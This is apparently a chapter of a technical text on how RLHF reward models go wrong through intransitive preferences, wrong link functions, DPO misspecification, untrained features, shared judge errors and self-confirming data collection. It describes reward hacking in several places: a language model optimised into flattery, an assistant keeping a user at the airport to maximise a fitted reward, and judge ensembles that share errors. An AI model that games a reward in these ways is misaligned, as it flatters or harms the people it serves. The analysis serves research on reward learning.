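Suppose that 50% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each person always picks the response they rank higher. A then beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20. Adding the log-odds of A over B and B over C gives about 2.6, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.41, so no rewards fit all three pairs.

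| Pairs that annotators compare | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C only | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| All three, A–B twice as often as each other pair | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0 |

With only two kinds of pair, the model fits its data perfectly, so neither developer would see any sign of misspecification. But although they questioned the same population, one would train a language model to prefer A and the other to prefer B.

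With equal weights, the fitted rewards predict that A beats B 46% of the time, that A beats C 74% of the time and that B beats C 76% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, but A's two win rates add up to 120% in both the model and the data, as the conditions require. B comes first because it does so well against C, although most people prefer A to B and 60% rank A first of all. If annotators compare A with B more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A takes the lead. (If the developer uses current estimates to decide which pairs to show, the weights may keep changing as data arrive.)

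Xing gives an example with almost the same proportions but a different cause. On reflection, everyone would agree that A is better than B and B is better than C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. But annotators have limited attention, and some differences are harder to notice than others. Each observed log-odds is the true difference in reward multiplied by an attention factor, which is ten times larger for B against C than for A against C. The log-odds for A against B, A against C and B against C are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 5, and the fit puts B above A although the majority is right about every pair.

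The same data can come from people who want different things or from people who want the same thing but overlook some differences between the options. Putting B first is an error in Xing's example but at least defensible in the population with three rankings, because 40% of people there rank A last and only 10% rank B last.

### The Borda count

Many developers sample the two responses in a comparison from the same source. Suppose they draw both independently from a distribution D over responses. The weight wᵢⱼ is then proportional to DᵢDⱼ, and dividing the condition for response i by Dᵢ leaves

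Σⱼ Dⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ Dⱼ pᵢⱼ.

The right side is the chance that response i beats a randomly drawn candidate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. This is the response's Borda score, named after the Borda count, a voting rule. The left side is the same increasing function of rᵢ for every response, so a response with a higher reward always has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and credit Anderson and colleagues with the closest earlier version. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

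In the three-response example with equal sampling, B beats its two rivals 65% of the time on average, A 60% and C 25%, which is the order of the fitted rewards. For other distributions, A's Borda score minus B's is

0.1 (D_A + D_B) − 0.3 D_C,

so A comes first if C makes up less than a quarter of the candidates. C is nobody's favourite, yet how often the developer samples it decides which of the other two wins.

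Near-duplicates can change the outcome in the same way. Suppose the language model writes B in three wordings, and A and C in one each. If all five texts are equally likely and annotators are indifferent between the wordings of B, the extra wordings reduce C to a fifth of the candidates, and A overtakes B. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of variants of an answer often reflects how developers sample and filter responses as much as what people prefer.

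Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, their term for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is. They contrast the Borda count with averaging people's utilities. For example, suppose A is worth 1 more than B to 60% of people, and B is worth 10 more than A to the other 40%. On average, B is worth 3.4 more. If each person always picks the response they prefer, the comparisons don't record how strongly they prefer it, and a reward fitted to that pair favours A. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response, so that a developer can see when a score hides disagreement. In their experiments, this significantly reduced a chatbot's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safety training.

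Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) interpret the same conditions more favourably in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the trained model chooses between two responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the model then faces the same distribution of pairs as the annotators did, each person gets the same average utility as if a randomly drawn annotator had made each choice. In the three-response example with equal weights, the model picks A over B and B over C about 14 percentage points less often than annotators do, and A over C about 14 points more often. The effects of these errors on each person's average utility cancel out.

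This guarantee fails if the pairs change. If users only need the model to choose between A and B, it picks B 54% of the time, while a randomly chosen annotator would pick B 40% of the time. The guarantee also has little bearing on a model that a developer has optimised strongly for the fitted reward, because such a model would almost always give B.

### Evidence from real votes

Xing tested whether real comparisons violate the cycle condition, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. About 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could reproduce that part. Sampling noise alone would produce a cyclic share of about 2.5% on average, and it produced a share at least as large as the observed one in fewer than 1%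 of simulations.

The misfit is real but small. The best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that is noise. When ties were counted as half a win for each side, the evidence of misfit was no longer significant at the 5% level. The Bradley–Terry model therefore seems nearly adequate for ranking whole language models. It could fit rewards for single responses less well, because each score in the Arena data averages over many prompts and voters, which may cancel some disagreements.

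The scores can fail to measure quality even when the cyclic part is small. Xing also allows for annotators who favour one response by default, for instance because it is longer or comes first. If each response i has its own appeal bᵢ, unrelated to its quality, then the default preference for i over j is bᵢ − bⱼ. These differences sum to zero around any cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the rewards include the bias.

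We cannot separate attention from reward using choices alone, just as we could not separate β from reward in the previous section. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that few people notice.

Response times could help measure the size of the gap between two options. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the researchers knew which bar was closer and by how much. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, because people were slower when the bars were nearly tied. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, but annotation platforms typically record response times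 already.

### An interval for the difference between A and B

Suppose the three responses do have true rewards, perhaps the ones people would assign after careful thought. Each observed log-odds is then a difference in true rewards plus an unknown error. The interval of Andrews and colleagues applies to data of this form, but they do not use it for preference comparisons, so the calculation here is our own. The interval allows errors of any size but treats all error directions as equally likely.

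There are three log-odds and two unknowns, since we can set C's reward to zero. With identity weights, so that each log-odds counts equally, least squares puts A's reward 0.33 below B's. (The Bradley–Terry fit put it only 0.15 below, because likelihood gives less weight to pairs with lopsided results.) The remaining squared misfit is J = 1.61 and σ_v, the factor that converts misfit into uncertainty about this difference, is 0.82. With one degree of freedom, the 95% interval is

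−0.33 ± √1.61 × 0.82 × 12.7 = −0.33 ± 13.2.

The data are therefore no use for judging which response is better. A difference of 13 would mean odds of about 400,000 to one, far higher than an analyst would expect from human judges. As with the two laboratories, an analyst can't reliably infer the hidden errors from one visible inconsistency.

More responses would narrow the interval. If annotators compared all 45 pairs among ten responses, and the misfit per degree of freedom stayed the same, the half-width would fall to about 1.15. But, as with the ten laboratories that shared a faulty reference sample, the narrower interval could be in the wrong place. If annotators simply favour longer responses, the analyst may see no misfit, and her interval would shrink to a single wrong value.

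### When a wrong link function does no harm

Even if people share one reward function and judge attentively and without bias, the probability that they prefer i to j may be some increasing function G of rᵢ − rⱼ other than the logistic curve σ. Such a function is called a link. If the developer draws candidates independently from one distribution and fits a separate reward to each response, the fitted rewards are still in the right order. This follows from the argument about Borda scores, because a response with a higher true reward beats a random candidate more often under any such G.

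Reward models cannot give every response a separate reward, since they have to score responses that no annotator has seen. In the simplest version, r(y) = θᵀφ(y), where φ(y) lists features of the response and θ contains their weights. Results by Ruud in 1983 and by Li and Duan in 1989 imply that fitting the wrong link can still recover θ up to a positive multiple. Let x be the difference between the two responses' features. The main conditions are that

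- preferences depend on x only through θᵀx;
- the average of x, among comparisons with the same θᵀx, is a linear function of θᵀx, as it is when x has a normal distribution;
- the loss is convex in the predicted log-odds and has a unique minimiser.

For any weights b, replacing the predicted log-odds bᵀx with its average over all comparisons that have the same θᵀx can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex and the preferences depend only on θᵀx. If the order of the two responses is random, there is no intercept, and the linearity condition makes this average c θᵀx for some constant c. So some multiple of θ does at least as well as b. The best multiple is positive because a larger θᵀx makes a preference more likely.

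Logistic regression easily meets the convexity condition, and its minimiser is unique unless some features are redundant. The condition on features is much harder to meet. Suppose each unit of accuracy adds 2 to a response's true reward and annotators do not care about headings, but they click at random on a fifth of comparisons. The more accurate response then wins 80.5% of the time if it leads by one unit and 88.6% if it leads by two. Suppose also that neither response has headings in the one-unit pairs, while only the more accurate response has them in the two-unit pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit gives accuracy a weight of 1.42 per unit and headings a weight of −0.78. A developer who optimised this reward would teach the language model to avoid headings, even though annotators do not care about them.

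The negative weight compensates for random clicks, which keep the win rate from approaching 100%. If the more accurate response also had headings in half of the one-unit pairs, the average difference in headings would be proportional to the difference in accuracy. The condition would then hold, and headings would get a weight of zero, even with the same annotators behaving the same way.

Many real features, such as headings, are either present or absent, and others, such as length, have skewed distributions. There is no reason to expect their averages to be linear in the true reward, which nobody knows in advance. The first condition also fails whenever annotators disagree about the weights. A neural reward model learns its features along with their weights, so the theorem applies at best to the final layer, and only if a developer has fixed the features.

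Experiments with artificial preferences show that a wrong link can worsen results. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) replaced the logistic link with an average of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions. The further apart the curves were, the lower the true reward achieved by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. A method that makes no assumption about the link did best at every shift. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the wrong link distorted the learned reward in control tasks and led to worse behaviour, while a method that used only which behaviour was better, not by how much, still performed well. Both papers chose the link in advance, so their experiments don't measure how far human preferences depart from the logistic curve.

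### A good fit to the wrong quantity

A Bradley–Terry model can also be exactly right about the data and wrong about what its rewards mean. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) considers datasets in which the preferred and rejected responses are independent of each other. Let p₊(y) be the frequency of response y among the preferred responses and p₋(y) its frequency among the rejected ones. Given two responses, the odds that y is the preferred one are

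p₊(y) p₋(y′) / [ p₊(y′) p₋(y) ],

so the model holds exactly with reward log p₊(y)/p₋(y). If a developer used expert answers as the preferred responses and an older model's answers as the rejected ones, this reward would measure how much a text resembles the experts' writing. That might be a good guide to quality, but only to the extent that the experts' answers differ from the model's because they are better.

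When annotators compare clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt this. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but the clip ends before it crashes, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip because it contains no damage. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which for predictable outcomes is

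V(start) − [ sum of rewards + V(end) ],

where V is the highest return attainable from a state. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape 5. If the car could have stopped safely when the first clip began, that clip has a regret of 100. If a scrape was the best outcome still possible in the second, its regret is zero.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The sum-of-rewards model doesn't guarantee this, even when people follow it exactly. One reason is that clips usually have equal length. If each step through a maze has a reward of −1, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of the same length, but it makes wandering forever better than reaching the exit. In a grid-based task, regret also predicted people's actual preferences better than the sum of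 rewards and led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that people recognise the best course of action, which is less plausible where they have little expertise.

An analyst who assumes that people compare summed rewards, when they actually compare regret, may make only a small error. For a single step from s to s′ with reward r, the negative of the regret is r + V(s′) − V(s). This is the potential shaping of the previous section, with V as the potential and no discounting. The fitted reward therefore keeps the right optimal policy, apart from the unknown constant per step.

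The outcome is much worse if people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of where it ends, without subtracting the value of where it began. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this case. Suppose annotators compare two steps that start from the same state. Everything cancels except the values of the two end states, so the log-odds are V(s₁) − V(s₂). An analyst who gives each state a reward and ignores future value predicts r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂). Theorem 2 in the paper states that if such comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward r̂ equals V plus a constant. The model then fits the comparisons perfectly, but its reward for reaching a useful state includes the value the person expects from that state onward.

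Their Theorem 3 shows the result in an environment with three states. Suppose, for example, that a woman spends most days at home, worth 0, and manages to set off on a trip one day in ten. A day at the airport is worth −1 and the day of holiday that follows is worth 20, after which she is home again. At best, she averages 19 every 12 days, or about 1.6 a day. With home at 0, the fitted rewards are 15.8 for the airport and 18.4 for the holiday. On this scale, setting off for the holiday whenever possible earns about 2.9 a day, while staying at the airport earns 15.8. An assistant that maximises the fitted reward would therefore keep her at the airport for ever, where her true reward is −1 a day, the lowest possible average.

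Shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts the value of a state when the person leaves it. Here the assistant collects that value again every day she stays. Longer clips would give the analyst a mixture of reward and value, but in this example even a 17% weight on value is enough to keep her at the airport. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed weight above zero is enough if the final reward is large enough and the chance of setting off is small enough. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind. The danger is greatest where good outcomes are rare and a useful but unpleasant step towards them is easy to repeat.

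### Direct preference optimisation

DPO brings in another source of misspecification, which remains even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. It treats

τ log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

as the reward for response y, where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model before training and τ is the strength of the penalty for changing it. If π could give any probability to any response, this would be equivalent to fitting a reward model and then optimising it. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some reward functions in this way.

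*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then converges to the reward function it can represent that is closest to the true one in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The paper's example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model starts with equal probabilities and has one parameter. Raising it increases the probability of X relative to Z and decreases that of Y relative to Z by the same factor, and lowering it does the reverse, so the model can only represent rewards of the form (t, −t, 0).

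If annotators compare only X with Y, the fit gives t = −0.5, and the model correctly favours Y. If they compare only X with Z, it gives t = 1, and the model favours X and makes Y, the best response, less likely than before. With τ = 10, this lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.97, whereas fitting a reward model correctly and then optimising it would raise the average to about 1.02. When annotators compare all three pairs, the model switches from favouring Y to favouring X once X–Z comparisons are about 3.65 times as common as each of the others. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that DPO may end up with a very different policy from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback because DPO depends on the data distribution.

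Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adjusts each response's reward, but only in directions that would not change the policy if a developer optimised the reward separately, at least for small changes from the original model. In their example, the adjustments must raise the rewards of X and Y equally, while Z's reward can change freely. The combined reward (t + d, −t + d, e) then matches (1, 2, 0) exactly at t = −0.5, d = 1.5 and e = 0, so the weights no longer matter. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all twelve comparisons, which covered three language models, two benchmarks and two training settings.

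The correction works because some reward function fits all the preferences, but in the example with responses A, B and C, no reward function does. If a language model could give those three responses any probabilities, AuxDPO's adjustments would be of no use, and DPO would converge to the same rewards as the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Those rewards would rank B first if annotators compared the pairs equally often, and A first if they compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs.

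## What determines a reward model where the comparisons carry no information

A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, including some unlike anything in the comparisons. Most reward models have no explicit prior, so these scores depend on how the developer built and trained the model.

### Four substitutes for a prior

A reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model, the base model, which converts text into a long list of numbers called features. The developer adds a "head" that turns the features into a single score and fits it to the comparisons. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the developer freezes the base model and trains only a small head. If the head is linear, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. In other versions, training also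 changes the base model's weights.

Pretraining determines which features a head on a frozen model can use and, if the base model is trained further, where its weights start. The head usually starts from random values. Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero or towards their initial values. A quadratic penalty gives the same estimate as the posterior mode under a normal prior. Early stopping ends training before the fit is as close as possible, which leaves the weights nearer to where they started.

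### A feature that never varies

Suppose the reward for a response is

r = a × accuracy + b × number of flattering remarks,

and annotators compare responses that differ in accuracy but contain no flattery. The Bradley–Terry log-odds are then a times the difference in accuracy, and b does not appear in the likelihood. If a and b have independent N(0, 1) priors, the posterior for b is still N(0, 1) after ten comparisons or ten billion, as for any unidentified parameter that the prior does not link to an identified one.

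Gradient descent involves no stated prior. For each comparison, it changes the weights by

η (1 − p) × (features of the preferred response − features of the rejected one),

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. The difference in flattery is always zero, so b ends exactly where it started.

Suppose the comparisons have set a to 1, and the language model produces a new response that is one unit less accurate than the old one but contains five flattering remarks. The new response's reward minus the old one's is −1 + 5b.

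| Method | Final value of b | Reward of the new response relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent starting at b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent starting at b = −0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Weak penalty towards zero, trained to convergence | 0 | −1 |
| Posterior under the N(0, 1) prior | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean −1, standard deviation 5 |

All four predict the annotators' choices equally well, and testing them on more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between them. But a developer who optimised the reward in the top row would get a model that flatters.

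The third row requires very long training. Weight decay, a common penalty, shrinks each weight slightly at every step, but with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.01, ten thousand steps would remove only 0.1% of b's initial value.

### Features that rarely vary

If the responses in one comparison out of a thousand differ in flattery instead of accuracy, unlimited data and training would determine both weights. In practice, gradient descent corrects the flattery weight b about a thousand times more slowly than the accuracy weight a. Near even odds, where the loss is almost quadratic, b still has 99% of its initial error when the error in a has fallen to 0.005% of its initial value.

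Early stopping therefore resembles a prior. In least squares, stopping at time t leaves a fraction exp(−kt) of the initial error in a direction where the loss has curvature k. A quadratic penalty of strength 1/t towards the starting point leaves a fraction 1/(1 + kt). Both fractions are 1 if the data never vary in that direction (k = 0), and they are 37% and 50% when kt = 1. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) cites earlier work in which the two methods perform comparably when each is optimally tuned. But *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly efficient in cases where the best stopping time cannot.

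In networks with more than one layer, the starting point can have a less obvious effect. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) discusses diagonal linear networks, a simple kind in which many solutions may fit the data perfectly. Among these, gradient descent converges to the one that minimises a certain penalty, and the starting point determines that penalty.

As comparisons accumulate, an ordinary Bayesian prior loses influence in every direction they cover, but these substitutes may not. *RewardUQ* (2026), which evaluates ways to estimate reward models' uncertainty, trains some of its models with a penalty added to the average loss per comparison. This penalty has the same relative weight with a million comparisons as with a thousand. Training for a fixed number of steps similarly preserves the influence of the starting point. If developers instead fix the number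 of passes through the data, the number of steps grows with the data and the starting point gradually matters less.

Scarce data also leave the strength of a preference undetermined. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a binary choice shows only which option is preferred, so standard training has to learn the strength by generalising between comparisons. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B once, and the two rewards have independent normal priors. The most probable difference in reward is 0.67 if each prior has variance 1, and 3.9 if each has variance 100. Repeating the comparison many times would determine the strength, and other evidence about it can also help. In synthetic experiments with simulated response times, the ResponseRank method matched the standard one with 61–83% of the data.

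### When the base model mixes two features

So far the model has had a separate weight for flattery. Suppose instead that one base model represents each response by a single number, accuracy + 0.5 × flattery, and another by accuracy − 0.5 × flattery. The developer freezes both and fits a head to each using the same comparisons, which vary only in accuracy. Both heads end with a weight of 1, whatever their starting weights. The flattering response then scores 1.5 more than the old one with the first base model and 3.5 less with the second. This difference comes from the features, so changing the head's starting weight or adding more comparisons that vary only in accuracy would not remove it.

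### Missing coverage and misspecification

In the model with separate weights, the problem is missing coverage, because no comparison varies flattery. Adding comparisons that do vary it solves the problem completely. If the annotators' true weight on flattery is −0.5, these comparisons will bring b to −0.5 from any starting point. The privacy paper excludes the problem by assuming that any change in the weights would change at least one compared difference in reward.

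Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 pairs of clips with synthetic labels to each dataset, which helped the summed-reward model determine this constant. When suitable comparisons can't be collected, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust choice that accounts for all the rewards compatible with the feedback.

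When the model is misspecified, the comparisons can still determine a single estimate. Suppose annotators like a little flattery but not a lot, so that one flattering remark adds 0.5 to a response's true reward and three subtract 1.5. Half of the comparisons are between one remark and none, and half are between three and none. In the linear model, b converges to −0.36 from any starting point. The model therefore penalises a single flattering remark even though annotators like it, and more of the same data only makes the estimate more precise. A different mix of comparisons would give a different estimate.

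A more flexible model could remove the misspecification by giving each number of remarks its own reward, but it would then need comparisons for every number. Neither remedy helps if annotators reward flattery that they would reject on reflection, because the model would then correctly learn their bias.

### Values inherited from base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model ranked possible answers. Psychologists had already classified many of these words as expressing agency (success, freedom) or communion (love, family).

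Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any reward training.

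The ten reward models also differed in size, developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on the same comparisons with the same settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, stopped changing about a third of the way through training and never closed. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source, and found that more data reduced the gap. They estimate that about 100,000 comparisons are needed to mitigate it.

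For Llama and Gemma, then, the reward model depended on the base model with the data used, though the trend suggests that enough data would remove most of this dependence. But the gap between Llama and a third base model, Qwen, persisted at the largest data size, and it did not narrow at all during training on the 77,000 comparisons. We would expect this if the comparisons carried no information about the relevant difference, but very slow learning would look similar over this range.

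Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a regulariser to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Such a penalty could also preserve the base model's influence with any amount of data, though nobody has isolated its effect here. Adding many comparisons between agency and communion words would test coverage more directly. If missing coverage caused the gap, the gap should then close.

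Even the controlled runs changed the whole base model, including its architecture and size, so they don't show that pretraining text alone caused the gap. This limitation hardly matters to a developer choosing between Llama and Gemma. The choice of base model also affects the final language model in two ways. Training starts from a base model and penalises departures from it, and the reward it follows may have inherited biases from the reward model's own base.

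### Ensembles with different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues varied much less in an earlier experiment, reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size. The seed set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

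On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. For the largest size on a summarisation task, their mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model against one of them increased the disagreement. As in the flattery example, models that agreed on the original comparisons scored new kinds of response differently.

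Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) improved best-of-many selection on the summarisation task. According to a larger reward model, summaries chosen by ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single reward models.

Some errors remained in the ensemble because its members shared them. After training for helpfulness with either the ensemble or any of three of its five members as the reward model, about half of the responses contained lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the responses into a region where all members extrapolated in the same wrong way.

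They compared pretraining seeds using the same preference data, so they showed that chance in pretraining matters with those data, but not whether it would matter with unlimited comparisons. Lists did appear in the data, so more comparisons from the same source might eventually have corrected the models. Christian and colleagues have since found systematic differences between model families, which an ensemble built from a single family would miss.

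In the flattery example, if every member starts with b = 0.5, they all finish there, and their agreement is no evidence that 0.5 is right. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposes giving each member its own random prior. It proves that in linear regression with normal noise, fitting a model to randomly perturbed data, with a penalty for moving away from a random draw from the prior, produces an exact draw from the posterior. Where there are no data, each member keeps its own prior draw, so the spread of the ensemble is the spread of the prior.

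### What a Bayesian reward model can detect

A Bayesian reward model calculates this spread directly. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such models, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, from models that predict how ambiguous people's judgements will be. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, a linear head on fixed features has a normal prior with variance 1/λ for each weight. The posterior covariance is approximately the inverse of

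H = Σ w d dᵀ + λI,

where d is the difference in features between two compared responses and w is larger for comparisons whose outcome the model finds less certain. If no comparison varies flattery, the entry of H for b is just λ. The standard deviation of b stays at 1/√λ, and the model correctly reports that it is uncertain about the flattering response.

The size of that uncertainty is still an assumption, set by λ. The standard deviation of the flattering response's reward is about 5 with λ = 1 and about 0.5 with λ = 100. *RewardUQ* chose its regularisation settings using held-out comparisons from the same dataset as the training data, but these can't be used to choose λ for a feature that the dataset never varies. In its tests, the Bayesian head did best in most settings but not all, and the choice and size of the base model mattered most. The tests did not include training a language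 model on the rewards.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a way to use the uncertainty. If the posterior for a reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², a cautious developer should replace the reward by

μ − σ²/2τ,

where τ is the strength of the penalty for changing the original language model. With τ = 1 and λ = 1, the flattering response's score relative to the old one falls from −1 to −13.5, so the developer has no reason to produce it.

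Hahami and colleagues stress that this correction is only as informative as the posterior. In the earlier example, the base model represents a response as accuracy + 0.5 × flattery. After 10,000 comparisons of responses one unit apart in accuracy, the Bayesian head puts the flattering response 1.5 above the old one with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the correction is less than 0.001. The posterior covers uncertainty about the weight but not about the feature, so the standard deviation is small even though none of the compared responses contained flattery.

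### Errors that every judge shares

Combining several such models helps only if they err differently. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses this for any group of reward models or other automatic judges. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part common to all judges, with variance C, and a part of its own, with variance U, and that all these parts are independent. With J judges, the error of their average score has variance C + U/J. Their expected disagreement is U(J − 1)/J, which does not depend on C.

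| Five judges | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors (C = 1, U = 0.1) | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Only separate errors (C = 0, U = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The judges in the top row disagree a tenth as much as those in the bottom row, but their average has five times the error variance. Selecting the response with the highest average score then favors responses whose quality is overestimated. For errors with sufficiently thin tails and variance v, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate of the selected response's quality by √(2v log K), where K is the number of candidates. With 64 candidates, the bound is 2.91 for the top row and 1.29 for the bottom row. Adding similar judges to the top row, however many, would not lower its bound below 2.88.

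They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If we add any function of the response to its true quality and subtract the same function from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, no matter how many responses the judges score. Any contact resistance could fit the weld data for the same reason, with the discrepancy playing the role of the shared error.

Real reward models do share errors across base models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, built on three families of base model, with wrong answers to multiple-choice maths questions. Admitting uncertainty should raise a wrong answer's score, but it did so in only 0.7% to 26.7% of cases. An ensemble of these five would have agreed on most of the errors. The paper's correction raised the figures to between 46% and 66%, but it targets this particular bias, so applying it required knowing about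 the bias first. These results don't show whether the bias came from missing comparisons or from annotators who prefer confident answers, and more varied data would fix only the first cause.

Disagreement can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) discards the responses its automatic judges disagree on most, and warns that this could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem the others miss.

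Detecting an error that all the judges share requires a separate measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that one noisy measure is not enough, because its errors look the same as the judges' shared errors. Two measures can distinguish them if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the ensemble. An exact verifier is available for arithmetic, but not for how much flattery people would want on reflection.

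## When current estimates decide which data are collected next

Developers often use their current estimate to choose which data to collect next, for example by asking annotators about responses from their latest language model. Berk's theorem then no longer applies, because it requires every observation to come from the same distribution. As the estimate changes, so does the choice of data, which changes the pseudo-true value.

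### Two estimates that sustain themselves

Suppose, as before, that the true mean is x² and the model is θx, and that measurement noise has standard deviation 0.1. A learner measures at x = 2 if her estimate of θ exceeds 1.5, and otherwise at x = 1. The true mean is 4 at x = 2, where θ = 2 fits best, and 1 at x = 1, where θ = 1 fits best. An estimate near either value therefore leads her to take measurements that confirm it.

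Suppose one learner has the prior N(1.6, 1) and another has N(1.4, 1). The first measures at x = 2, gets a result near 4 and moves to an estimate of about 2. The second measures at x = 1 and moves to about 1. Moving the first learner across the threshold at this step would take a measurement error of about ten standard deviations, and moving the second would take about five. The gap of 0.2 between their prior means almost certainly leads to permanent disagreement, whereas with fixed inputs, two analysts whose prior means were 2 apart came to agree on 0.75.

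With noise of standard deviation 1, where a learner ends up also depends on chance. The first measurement alone moves the first learner below the threshold 15% of the time and the second learner above it 27% of the time. Each learner still ends up at 1 or 2, and the prior only changes how likely each outcome is.

Neither learner would notice that her model is wrong, because a straight line through the origin fits perfectly at a single input.

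### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general account of such resting points. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that the learner chooses action x. The misfit of θ is then

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × (KL divergence between the truth and the model at x),

so her own behaviour supplies the weights. The behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives positive probability only to values of θ with the smallest K(σ, θ). In other words, the belief best fits the data produced by acting on it.

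In the example, suppose x is effort, y is output, and raising effort from 1 to 2 is as bad for the learner as losing 1.5 units of output. A learner who believes the model expects the extra unit of effort to yield θ more output, so the threshold of 1.5 is her best rule. Estimates of 1 and 2 both support equilibria. The extra effort actually yields 3 more units, so a learner who settles at θ = 1 misses a net gain of 1.5 every time she acts.

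In a third equilibrium, she chooses x = 1 four times as often as x = 2. The best fit is then exactly 1.5, and she is indifferent between the two efforts. This equilibrium is unstable because a few extra measurements at x = 2 raise the estimate, and she then chooses x = 2 more often.

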